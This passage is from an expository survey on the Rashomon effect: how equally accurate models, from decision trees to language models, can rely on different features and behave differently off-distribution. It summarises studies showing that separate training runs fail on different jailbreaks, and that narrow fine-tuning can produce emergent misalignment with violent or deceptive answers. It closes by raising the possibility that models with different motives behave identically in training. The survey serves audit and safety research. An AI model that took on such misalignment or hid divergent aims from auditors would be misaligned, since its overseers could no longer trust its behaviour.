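The equivalent bound on the added loss of a neural network contains the factor (mα + 1)ᴷ − 1, where m is the width of the widest layer, α is the variance of the noise and K is the number of layers of weights. If mα = 1, this factor is 3 for two layers but about a million for 20. The bound is therefore of little use for deep networks unless the noise is tiny. An analyst can still measure each model's loss and reject those with too high a loss, but cannot predict from the theory how many will remain.

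On six small data sets, dropout produced models 29 to 306 times as fast as retraining. It was at least 1,100 times as fast as adversarial weight perturbation on the data sets where that method was timed. Dropout usually found more disagreement than retraining at the same loss, but less than adversarial weight perturbation. With larger networks, dropout can do worse than retraining, because its models all stay close to the original. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* suggests retraining a few networks and applying dropout to each. It also warns that all three methods underestimate the disagreement in the full set.

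Gradient boosting allows a different shortcut. It builds a model as a sum of small ones, usually trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. *RashomonGB* (Hsu, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) trains several alternatives in each round, then combines one from each round. With m alternatives in each of T rounds, there are mᵀ possible sums. Two alternatives in each of ten rounds give 1,024 models, and three give 59,049, which was more than the researchers could store. On a large income data set, each extra model took 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for retraining. But the combinations share many components, and Hsu and colleagues describe their search as local, so a thousand such models may vary much less than a thousand independent ones.

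### What retraining misses

According to *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026), the usual way to explore a set of neural networks is still to retrain from new random starting weights and keep the models that perform well enough. This method needs no special software and works for any model that a developer can train repeatedly. But *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) points out that the field lacks quantitative comparisons of sampling methods. Analysts can make such a comparison for decision trees by checking a sample against the complete list of models in the set.

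Xin and colleagues made this comparison on the Monk2 and COMPAS datasets and a survey about bar coupons, using four common ways of producing many trees. One was BART, a Bayesian sampler that draws trees according to how plausible they are given the data. The other three were random forests, the standard tree-building method CART, and the optimiser GOSDT, each run on many subsets of the data.

On the Monk2 dataset, BART found 488 distinct trees in 46 seconds, while TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ in the same time. Even if all 488 belonged to the set, they would make up about one in 200,000 of its members. The other three methods found roughly 20,000 trees each, or at most one in 5,000 of the set's members. Most of the trees from these four methods scored too badly to belong to the set. In one random forest run, only 196 of 767 distinct trees qualified.

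Resampling helps explain the poor scores. A bootstrap sample is drawn with replacement until it is as large as the original data set, and it leaves out about 37% of the original cases. A tree fitted to that sample may be excellent for it but not for the full data. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) likewise contrasts resampled models, whose quality is reduced, with members of the Rashomon set, which the whole training set supports.

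The raw counts probably exaggerate how much variety the samplers missed. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) found that many trees in sets listed by TreeFARMS have identical decision logic. For example, a tree that tests x₁ and then x₂ can give the same answers as one that tests x₂ first. The samplers may therefore have found a larger share of the distinct behaviours than of the trees. But the PRAXIS experiments showed a similar gap on four large data sets. A fast tree-builder, run on bootstrap samples for as long as PRAXIS took, found none of the estimated set or only a small fraction of it.

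Changing only the random seed lets every run use all the cases, but it still samples only the models that training tends to reach. On two of the six data sets in the dropout study, retrained networks showed almost no disagreement by some measures, while dropout found networks with similar loss that disagreed much more.

The diversity found among a few retrained models is therefore a minimum for the whole set. Suppose training produces a model with some unwanted behaviour in 1% of runs. There is a 90% chance that none of ten runs will produce such a model, and a 37% chance that none of 100 will. It takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If the set contains such models but training never reaches them, no number of runs will reveal them. Agreement among retrained models is better evidence about what a training procedure tends to produce than about what the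 set contains.

A poor sample can also affect practical decisions. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied programmes that have more qualified candidates than places. In one example, ten people, six of them qualified, compete for five places. There are 60 ways to select four qualified people and one unqualified person, but two equally good models produce only two of them. In a healthcare case study, the sampled models missed many allocations that were less discriminatory and just as useful. Better sampling would not recover all of these. The paper also attributes the omissions to the practice of always choosing the people with the lowest predicted risk, and to biases in the data that lead every good model to rate some qualified people as risky.

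### How far complete enumeration reaches

Among models that can represent complicated interactions between features, complete enumeration has progressed furthest with sparse decision trees. These trees usually have at most five levels of questions. With seven levels, SORTD did not finish within 150 hours on the data sets used in the PRAXIS experiments.

These classes are already enormous. Heile and colleagues count about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four with 20 yes-or-no features. (Xin and colleagues give a larger figure for only ten features, evidently because they count differently.) Heile and colleagues' method gives about 6.6 × 10⁸² trees of depth five for the Churn data, which have 472 features and which SORTD handled exactly. The exact version of ArborEnum searched a larger class for the Adult income data, which have 27,237 possible thresholds. The search took about 39 hours and covered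 up to 3 × 10¹³⁷ trees, although many of those divide the cases in the same way.

A language model has far too many possible weight settings to list this way. A depth-five tree contains at most 31 questions, while even a small language model today may have a billion weights. If each weight uses 16 bits, the number of possible settings has about 4.8 billion digits, compared with 138 digits for the Adult trees. Many settings compute the same function, but no known method removes enough duplicates to make a list feasible.

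Faster computers alone would not close the gap, because the tree algorithms depend on a property that neural networks lack. A tree's score is a sum over its leaves, so errors in one finished branch remain whatever happens in the others. TreeFARMS can therefore reject millions of trees after examining a small part of one. In a neural network, later weights can compensate for earlier ones, so fixing a few weights usually reveals little about the lowest loss the rest could achieve. For networks of that size, a search may find a good model with an unwanted property, but it cannot rule one out by failing to find it.

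## How differently can equally accurate models use the same features?

Fisher and colleagues measure how much a single model depends on a feature, and then how widely that dependence varies across a Rashomon set.

### Feature reliance

*Feature reliance* is the factor by which a model's error grows when the information in one feature is destroyed. Fisher and colleagues, who call it model reliance, destroy the information by shuffling. They take the feature's value from one case and combine it with the outcome and the other features of an unrelated case. The feature keeps its usual spread of values but no longer carries any information about the outcome. Then

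reliance = error after shuffling / original error.

A reliance of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference, and 2 means that it doubles the error. Fisher and colleagues average over every possible pairing of two different cases, or 159,600 pairings for 400 cases. Breiman's older version, for random forests, used a single random shuffle.

For linear models with squared error, they derive an exact formula. When the features are standardised, the reliance on x₁ is

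1 + 2w₁(c − ρw₂)/L

where c is the covariance between x₁ and the outcome, ρ is the correlation between the features, and L is the model's error. For the two thermometers, ρ is 0.99 and c is 0.995. With noise of variance 1, the formula gives these values:

| Weights | Error | Reliance on x₁ | Reliance on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.21, −0.21), model A | 1.010 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| (1, 0) | 1.005 | 2.98 | 1.00 |
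| (0.5, 0.5), the best model | 1.000 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| (0, 1) | 1.005 | 1.00 | 2.98 |
| (−0.21, 1.21), model B | 1.010 | 1.08 | 3.87 |

Shuffling a feature shows whether a particular model uses it, whereas deleting the feature and refitting shows whether other features can replace it. The best model that uses only x₂ has an error of about 1.005, so deleting x₁ and refitting raises the error by 0.5%. But shuffling x₁ raises the error of the best two-feature model by 50%. Someone auditing a deployed model needs to know whether that model uses x₁.

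### The range over all good models

*Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among all models in the Rashomon set. For either thermometer, it runs from about 1.00 to 3.87. If the correlation were only 0.5, the range would be 1.35 to 1.66 at the same tolerance.

If the minimum of the range is high, every good model relies on the feature. At a correlation of 0.5, for example, shuffling x₁ raises the error of every good model by at least 35%. If the maximum is low, no good model's accuracy depends much on the feature, so an analyst can drop it with little loss of accuracy. When the minimum is low and the maximum is high, as at a correlation of 0.99, the data don't show how much a particular good model relies on the feature, and an analyst can find out only by examining that model.

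A low maximum shows that no good model gains accuracy from a feature on ordinary data, but some good models may still use the feature. Suppose the thermometer data also include a feature x₃ that is unrelated to the outcome and to both readings. Every linear model's reliance on x₃ is exactly 1, because x₃ is as uninformative before shuffling as after. Yet a tolerance of 0.01 allows a model to give x₃ a weight of 0.1, and if x₃ reached 50 after deployment, that model's prediction would move by 5.

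Fisher and colleagues used the range to study COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk and that they could not inspect. Critics feared that the tool relied on race or on stand-ins for race. Using records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the researchers looked for models that predicted the tool's violence score, not whether the defendants reoffended. They chose a flexible class of regression models and a tolerance of about 10% of the loss.

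Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age, prior convictions and whether the current charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Every good imitation of COMPAS in the class therefore relied on the second group of variables, and some relied on neither race nor sex. Allowing for sampling error raised the upper limit for race and sex to 1.73 and reduced the lower limit for the other group to 1.62.

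These limits apply to COMPAS only if the class contains a good model that relies on the variables as much as COMPAS does. Fisher and colleagues tested a similar assumption in simulations by using straight-line models to study a curved relationship. Their intervals were reliable up to moderate curvature but failed when the curvature was stronger. They also warn that prior convictions can partly stand in for race, because arrest rates differ between groups. A model that relies little on race as a recorded variable could therefore still use it indirectly through prior convictions.

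Xin and colleagues could calculate the range of each feature's importance exactly for decision trees, because they had listed every good tree. In the bar-coupon survey, with a penalty of 0.01 per leaf and a tolerance of 5%, the two most important features in every good tree both recorded how often a person goes to bars. Their minimum and maximum importance were both high. In the COMPAS data, features that count prior offences generally had high maximums, so some good trees depend on them heavily, but not necessarily all.

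Differences can also appear between model classes. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of model on credit data from FICO. Parikh reports the results as AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case of one outcome above a random case of the other. Logistic regression reached 0.801, neural networks 0.792 and random forests 0.757. Boosted trees relied on an external risk rating, and shuffling it raised their loss by 18%. Logistic regression relied instead on the share of revolving credit that applicants had used, and shuffling that feature raised its loss by 23%.

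A lender who used one of these models would explain credit risk differently from a lender who used the other. But the models are not all equally good by a strict standard. The random forests' AUC is 0.044 lower than logistic regression's, and Parikh's summary gives no AUC for the boosted trees.

### What good models have in common

A range of importance values describes only the two most extreme models. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) introduced a method that gives each feature a distribution of importance by averaging over all the good models and over random variation in the sample. The method requires a model class whose Rashomon set researchers can compute, which in 2023 meant decision trees, linear models and generalised linear models. According to Parikh, a 2025 successor by Donnelly and colleagues gives bounds on importance that also account for unrecorded variables.

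These distributions are useful to a scientist who wants to know how much a feature usually matters, but less useful to an auditor worried about one rare kind of model, because a rare model barely affects an average over millions of models.

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) are more cautious and keep only the statements about importance on which every good model agrees. To show why, they trained five small neural networks on artificial data with four features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75 and were equally important by construction. All five networks predicted well, with typical errors of 0.47 to 0.62 for an outcome whose standard deviation was 4.91.

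The researchers then asked how much each feature contributed to the prediction for one input. Four networks ranked x₂ above x₁, while the fifth, the second most accurate, ranked x₁ above x₂. All five placed both features above the other two. The method therefore ranks x₁ and x₂ above the other features but leaves their order relative to each other open, whereas averaging the five networks would have put x₂ first. For linear models, kernel regression and random forests, Laberge and colleagues apply the same rule to the Rashomon set itself instead of a handful of trained models.

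More data can bring explanations closer together. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, selected three well-performing models for each of five public data sets and compared their explanations at different training sample sizes. Explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 cases and agreed more as the sample grew. This is encouraging for analysts with large samples, but comparing three models reveals little about the extremes of a set of equally accurate models, and a larger sample would not distinguish between the two thermometers.

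### Disagreement about individual cases

Reliance describes a model's average behaviour, but someone who has been refused a loan will want to know whether an equally accurate model would have approved it. *Predictive multiplicity* is disagreement among equally accurate models about individual cases. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define two measures of it, both relative to a baseline model, which is normally the most accurate one available:

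- *Ambiguity* is the share of cases for which at least one good model gives a different prediction from the baseline.
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if one good model replaced the baseline.

One of their examples has two yes-or-no features, which divide 100 people into four groups of 25. The correct answer is yes for people with exactly one of the features. Every linear classifier gets at least one group wrong, and for each group there is a classifier that gets only that group wrong. Any two of these four classifiers disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. But everyone's prediction depends on which classifier is used, so ambiguity is 100%.

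Parikh describes ambiguity as the share of cases on which two models in the set conflict. This matches the original definition only if the conflicting pair can differ from case to case.

Marx and colleagues used linear classifiers to predict rearrest on the COMPAS data. Among classifiers with an error rate at most one percentage point above the baseline's, they found an ambiguity of 44% and a discrepancy of 17%. When they fitted 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions with different settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of only 7%. They conclude that such informal checks can detect multiplicity but should not be used to certify its absence.

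Both measures count changed decisions, so a shift in a score from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as much as one from 0.01 to 0.99 if the cut-off is 0.5. Hsu and Calmon introduced *Rashomon capacity* to measure the spread of the scores themselves. For a case x, each good model h gives a list of probabilities h(x), one for each possible answer. The capacity is 2 to the power C, where

C = max over P of [ min over q of the average of KL(h(x) ‖ q) ].

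Here P assigns weights to the good models, and the average uses those weights. The list q is the set of probabilities closest to the models' scores under that average. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, here in bits. The maximum is reached at the weights that make the models most spread out. Capacity is 1 if all good models give the same scores, and it equals the number of possible answers if, for each answer, some good model is certain of it.

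Hsu and Calmon trained 1,000 small networks on COMPAS. The lowest loss was 0.68, and they kept the networks with a loss below 0.685. For one 58-year-old man, the scores from these networks ranged from 0.343 to 0.987. Those two scores give a capacity of about 1.33 on a scale from 1 to 2. The scale is not intuitive, since scores of 0.1 and 0.5 give only about 1.11. Hsu and Calmon warn that a value above 1.1 can reflect an important difference.

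Disagreement between any two models must shrink as they become more accurate. Wherever two yes-or-no classifiers disagree, one of them is wrong, so they cannot disagree on a larger share of cases than the sum of their error rates. If the baseline has an error rate of e, then

discrepancy ≤ 2e + ε.

The baseline in the COMPAS study had an error rate of 32.7%, so the discrepancy could be as high as 66.4%. With an error rate of 1% and a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, it could be at most 2.1%.

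Ambiguity has no such limit. Hsu and Calmon imagine 1,000 cases and a tolerance of one error. A rich enough model class may contain, for every case, a model that gets only that case wrong. Ambiguity relative to a perfect baseline would then be 100%, although discrepancy would be only 0.1%.

### Why reliance can differ when predictions do not

Two highly accurate classifiers must therefore agree on nearly all ordinary cases, but may still rely on different features. Marx and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that give the same answers on all the training data but lead to different conclusions about which of two features matters.

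The thermometers show where such a difference can appear. Suppose that the correlation is exactly 1, so that x₁ = x₂ in every case that occurs. Consider models with weights (w, 1 − w), whose predictions are

wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂ = x₂ + w(x₁ − x₂).

If one model has w = a and another has w = b, their predictions differ by

(a − b)(x₁ − x₂).

This is zero whenever x₁ = x₂, so no number of ordinary inputs can distinguish the two models. Distinguishing them requires an input with x₁ ≠ x₂.

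They still rely on x₁ to different degrees. The original error is 1 for every such model, since they all make the same predictions. Shuffling replaces x₁ with an unrelated reading whose difference from x₂ has variance 2, so the error becomes 1 + 2w². Reliance on x₁ is therefore 3 for the model (1, 0), 1.5 for (0.5, 0.5) and 1 for (0, 1).

The difference comes entirely from inputs that shuffling creates. Exchanging the x₁ values of two ordinary cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), produces (−1, 1) and (1, −1), neither of which ever occurs. The second is the test that separated models A and B.

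The same argument applies to any feature and any two models that agree on every input that occurs. Their errors are equal before shuffling, and afterwards can differ only on inputs that do not occur. A difference in reliance is therefore evidence that the models behave differently off-distribution. Shuffling is an off-distribution test, even though each individual value comes from the original data.

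At a correlation of 0.99, shuffling raises the typical difference between the predictions of A and B from about 0.2 to about 2.

Fisher and colleagues recognise that shuffling can create impossible combinations. To avoid them, they offer a conditional version that exchanges values of x₁ only between cases with the same x₂. For the thermometers at a correlation of 0.99, this shrinks the range of reliance on x₁ from 1.00–3.87 to about 1.00–1.02. At a correlation of exactly 1, the exchange leaves every input unchanged, so every model's conditional reliance is 1. Avoiding impossible combinations therefore also removes the inputs on which the models differ most.

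An auditor with black-box access must find or construct inputs that break the correlation, but in this example an auditor with white-box access could see from the weights (1, 0) that the model ignores x₂.

If the first thermometer fails in deployment and starts giving readings unrelated to the temperature, model A's error will nearly quadruple, while the error of the model (0, 1) will not change. If both thermometers keep working, the choice between the two models will make almost no difference.

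## Do neural networks and language models show the effect?

Neural networks show the effect, including the language models that researchers have retrained. Nobody can list all the good networks the way Xin and colleagues listed good decision trees, so researchers run one training procedure many times and compare the finished models, especially on inputs unlike the training data. These comparisons show only the minimum amount by which good networks vary.

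### The first large retraining studies

The best-known studies date from 2019 and 2020 and used networks far smaller than today's. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline (the whole procedure that turns data into a finished model) *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Underspecification does harm when those models behave differently on other kinds of data.

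One of D'Amour and colleagues' examples is a simple epidemic model rather than a neural network. It has two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is still susceptible and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the first case counts determine only that difference. Values of β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 1.2 and D = 1. But at the peak, about 30% of the population would be infected with the first pair of values and 1.5% with the second. The researchers found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D used in the fitting.

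They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a narrower task.) The table gives each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
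|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on the corrupted ones. BiT was much more accurate on every test, but its copies varied more than the ResNet-50 copies on three of the five tests with unusual images, so a bigger network and more data did not reliably remove the differences between copies.

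D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from *structural failure*, in which the most accurate model for the training data is the wrong one for deployment. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors drew around suspicious lesions. The marks carry information about the doctors' judgement, so a model that ignored them would score worse in testing. Every well-trained copy should use them, and so every copy should fail in a clinic where no doctor has examined the patient yet. But when a pipeline is underspecified, identical training runs produce models that fail in different ways, and some may not fail at all.

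The distinction matters to an auditor because a structural failure found in one model is likely to affect every model from the same pipeline, whereas an underspecified pipeline may need a separate audit for each model it produces. Fixing a structural failure also requires different data or a different objective, while an underspecified pipeline may already be able to produce an acceptable model that scores just as well.

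Networks can share a failure and still differ in how severe it is. The ResNet-50 copies lost an average of 56 points of accuracy on pixelated images, far more than they differed from one another. Retraining cannot show whether the shared loss is structural, because training may favour fragile networks even if the set of equally good networks also contains robust ones.

### One hundred copies of BERT

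In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies began with the same pretrained BERT. Only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer differed.

The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on an ordinary test, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a diagnostic test that contains sentences on which common shortcuts fail. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model will get this wrong if it assumes that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. On examples that swap subject and object, the copies' accuracy ranged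 from 0.0% to 66.2%.

Guessing would score 50%, so even the best copy had not mastered the grammar. The copies behaved fairly consistently on five of the six main HANS categories, so an auditor who tested only those five would have concluded that the copies were nearly interchangeable.

The two kinds of copy also differed in their weights. *Loss basins* are regions of low loss in the space of weights, separated by regions of higher loss. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the copies that handled the word-overlap examples relatively well in one basin and the copies that relied on the shortcut in another. An auditor with white-box access could in principle find such a grouping, but would still need test results to tell which group relied on the shortcut.

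D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment by pretraining a larger BERT five times and fine-tuning each version 20 times. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large body of text.) They measured how strongly each model associated occupations with men or women when it rated the similarity of two sentences. The correlation between a model's associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Yet the models were about equally good at rating similarity, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the gender associations.

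Smaller differences need more caution, because equally good models will score differently on a finite test by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this noise from real variation. The paper describes 1,000 fine-tunings each of a smaller and a larger BERT on one task. The standard deviations of their error rates were 0.80 and 2.24 percentage points, or an estimated 0.21 and 2.08 with the test-set noise removed. Noise therefore accounted for about 93% of the variance among the smaller models but only 14% among the larger ones. Test-set noise could not plausibly explain a range from 0% to 66%.

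### Language models trained from scratch

Fine-tuned copies of a model share most of their training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 complete pretraining runs to see how much models vary without that shared training. There were ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Within each size, nearly all the runs reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

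Their individual answers matched less well. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It stayed at about 0.5 from early in training until the end. For questions with four equally common answers, that would mean two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Measures of gender bias also varied widely, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models.

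Two runs were clear outliers in accuracy. Both were at the largest size, and both had sudden jumps in their loss during training.

Two studies used smaller samples. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a model with 3 billion parameters. The runs averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 across a range of tasks, while their scores on a grammar test spread over 1.6 points. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) examines training a model on artificial symbol sequences before it sees ordinary text. Each setup was run three times, and some setups made learning more efficient in one run and less efficient in another, so a single run could have led to the wrong conclusion about whether the setup helped.

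There is also evidence that runs become more alike as models grow and see more data. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the PolyPythias runs at each model size. They measured the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities that two runs gave to the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

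At first the runs became similar because they all learned how common each token was. They then diverged sharply as they began to use context, even though every run was getting better at prediction. In the last and longest phase they slowly became more alike again, and larger models did so faster. The smallest models finished about as far apart as they had started.

If the trend continues, frontier models trained on the same data might agree closely about ordinary text. But on rare tokens, runs ended further apart than they began, an exception that is hidden in the average and matters for audits. Fehlauer and colleagues also measured agreement on text like the training data, and as the thermometer example showed, models can agree there and still differ elsewhere.

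### Refusals and other safety behaviour

Ordinary test scores don't show whether models from separate training runs are equally safe. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse.

The researchers started with 75 pretrained models of 1 billion parameters, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data sets. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same training examples in a different order. They then sampled 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from all 150 versions, and recorded how often each prompt got past each model's safety training.

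Two models from the same pretraining run had nearly the same weaknesses. Their success rates across prompts had a correlation of 0.984, after correction for the randomness of sampled answers. The correlation was 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models whose data also differed. So, measured by the drop in correlation, a new pretraining run changed the pattern of refusals about five times as much as the further change in data did.

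For the average failure rate, by contrast, the choice of data explained an estimated 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run 32% and the order of the safety examples 19%, although these estimates have wide margins of error. An overall safety score may therefore depend heavily on a developer's data, while which requests a model mishandles depends more on the individual run.

Repeating a run with the same seed did not reproduce the model. Chang and colleagues did this twice for one data set, and the original and repeated runs had an average correlation of only 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds. Graphics processors do not carry out every calculation the same way each time, and small differences early in training can grow. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model rebuilt from the same code, data and seed will share the original's weaknesses.

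Two checks support the main result. The automated judge that identified refusals missed many of them, so the researchers themselves labelled 1,200 answers from four models. Models from the same run still resembled each other more than models from different runs. The pattern also appeared in smaller models. The correlation between different runs on the same data was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at 1 billion, which is at most weak evidence that runs converge as models get larger.

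The seed can matter even when every run begins from the same model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two harmless sets of instructions, using five seeds for each combination, and then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Fine-tuning raised this share substantially in every combination of model and data, but the size of the increase varied with the seed.

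Some of that nine-point difference came from randomness in how a language model chooses its words, rather than from training. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measures this randomness in fixed models. At a common sampling setting, an average of 19.4% of decisions flipped between refusing and complying, and at the least random setting 7.8% did. *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity* (Ganesh, 2025) also reports over 50% inconsistency on several tests of factual accuracy when one model received differently structured prompts, although its overall accuracy was stable. Such flips are not a Rashomon effect, because the model stays the same, but an auditor who asks each of two models a question only once could mistake them for a difference between the models.

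### Emergent misalignment

Models may refuse different requests without having different aims. *Emergent misalignment* is closer to a change of motivation. A model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may begin to give violent or deceptive answers to unrelated questions.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open-weight models of up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, with two seeds each. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on secure code. They asked the models to complete 240 neutral sentences and scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Training on insecure code made two models significantly more misaligned with both seeds and three with only one. The other seven showed no significant increase in misalignment with either seed.

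The evidence that the seed decided whether those three models became misaligned is weaker than it first appears. In Llama-3.1-70B, for example, insecure code lowered the alignment score by 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other. Only the second drop was statistically significant, but the score fell in both runs, and two runs are too few to measure how much the results vary between seeds.

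The models saved during training provide better evidence. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned all of the measured coding skill by step 8 of 40, when it was not yet significantly more misaligned than the comparison model. By the end of training, the misalignment gap between them was 4.42 points. The step-8 and final models were about equally good at the task but behaved very differently outside it. Across the seven affected runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the skill before the misalignment became detectable.

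Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for the size of the training steps. They looked for a run that had a lower training loss than another run but gave better-aligned answers, and found no clear example. The few differences they found were small and shrank as they collected more answers, as one would expect of noise. In most cases, misalignment increased as the loss fell.

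The two findings can be reconciled because the studies defined equal performance differently. Schreiber and Goldstein compared how well the models wrote insecure code, while Zhang and colleagues compared training loss, which can keep falling after the skill has levelled off. An early, well-behaved version may therefore belong to the Rashomon set by the first standard but not by the second. Zhang and colleagues also varied only the training schedule, using one combination of model and data, so there may be other well-behaved solutions that their search could not reach.

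Agreement between runs is not always reassuring either, because both runs can produce a misaligned model. In this experiment, only two models became misaligned with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

### Agents with identical behaviour

A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing a series of actions, each of which affects the situations it meets next. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) extends the effect to policies, using a stricter definition than usual. The policies must learn from the same data and take the same action in every situation they can reach while pursuing a given goal, but differ internally.

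A few trial runs cannot establish that two policies are identical, because chance events may lead the same policy to succeed once and fail the next time. Gross and colleagues therefore worked in environments for which they had a complete mathematical description, and proceeded as follows:

1. A program calculated the best policy for a goal and recorded its action in every state of the environment.
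2. The researchers trained several neural networks to imitate those actions, each from different starting weights.
3. For each network, a verification tool built a map of all the states that the network's policy could reach, with the probability of every transition.
4. The researchers kept the networks whose maps were identical. They then ranked the features by how strongly a small change in each would affect a network's output.

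Some networks behaved identically but had different feature importance rankings. For instance, one might depend mainly on the fuel level and another on the agent's position.

Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot always starts with ten units of fuel and burns one per step. One policy turns back when five units remain, and another turns back after five steps. The fuel level always equals ten minus the number of steps, so the policies act identically in every state the robot can reach. If the robot instead starts with eight units, the first policy turns back after three steps and gets home. The second turns back after five steps, with three units left for a five-step journey home, so the robot is stranded.

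Gross and colleagues found signs of such differences when they changed the environment. Combining the policies in a set made the agent more robust to the change than relying on a single policy. Their proof of identical behaviour covers only the environment they modelled, which must be small enough for a computer to map. No such map is available for a language model that browses the web or edits software. Different feature rankings also don't prove that two policies have different goals, since the policies may be using different cues to pursue the same goal.

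### The missing evidence at the frontier

No published study has trained a frontier model from scratch many times. Chang and colleagues stopped at 1 billion parameters because larger runs cost so much more. They cite Madaan and colleagues, who pretrained ten models of 7 billion parameters. Each run took about 15,000 hours of A100 chip time, so all ten would have taken a single chip about 17 years. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the saved versions from those runs are not public, so other researchers cannot test them for differences in safety.

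Estimates for frontier models therefore rest on small models that researchers pretrained repeatedly and larger ones that they only fine-tuned repeatedly. Repeating only the fine-tuning may reveal very little of the variation. In the study by Chang and colleagues, models that shared a pretraining run had almost the same weaknesses, so an experiment that varied only the safety training would have missed most of the differences. But in the study by McCoy and colleagues, fine-tuning alone produced copies that scored anywhere from 0% to 66% on the same examples. The more important stage seems to depend on the behaviour and the kind of training, so neither result gives a reliable figure for a frontier model.

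A developer who trains a model only once also cannot tell whether it is typical. Van der Wal and colleagues could identify their two outliers only because they had eight other runs of the same size to compare them with.

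## Can different motives produce the same training behaviour?

Different motives can produce the same training behaviour whenever each gives a system a reason to do what training rewards. Retraining experiments show that equally good models can act differently, but they don't show what those models aim at. The most developed account of how their aims could differ, the behavioral selection model, is theoretical.

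### Three ways to get the best score

On this account, many *cognitive patterns* together control an AI's decisions. A cognitive pattern is any computation inside the AI that affects what it does, and it is influential if removing it would change the AI's choices in many situations. Motivations are the cognitive patterns that make an action more likely because of its expected results.

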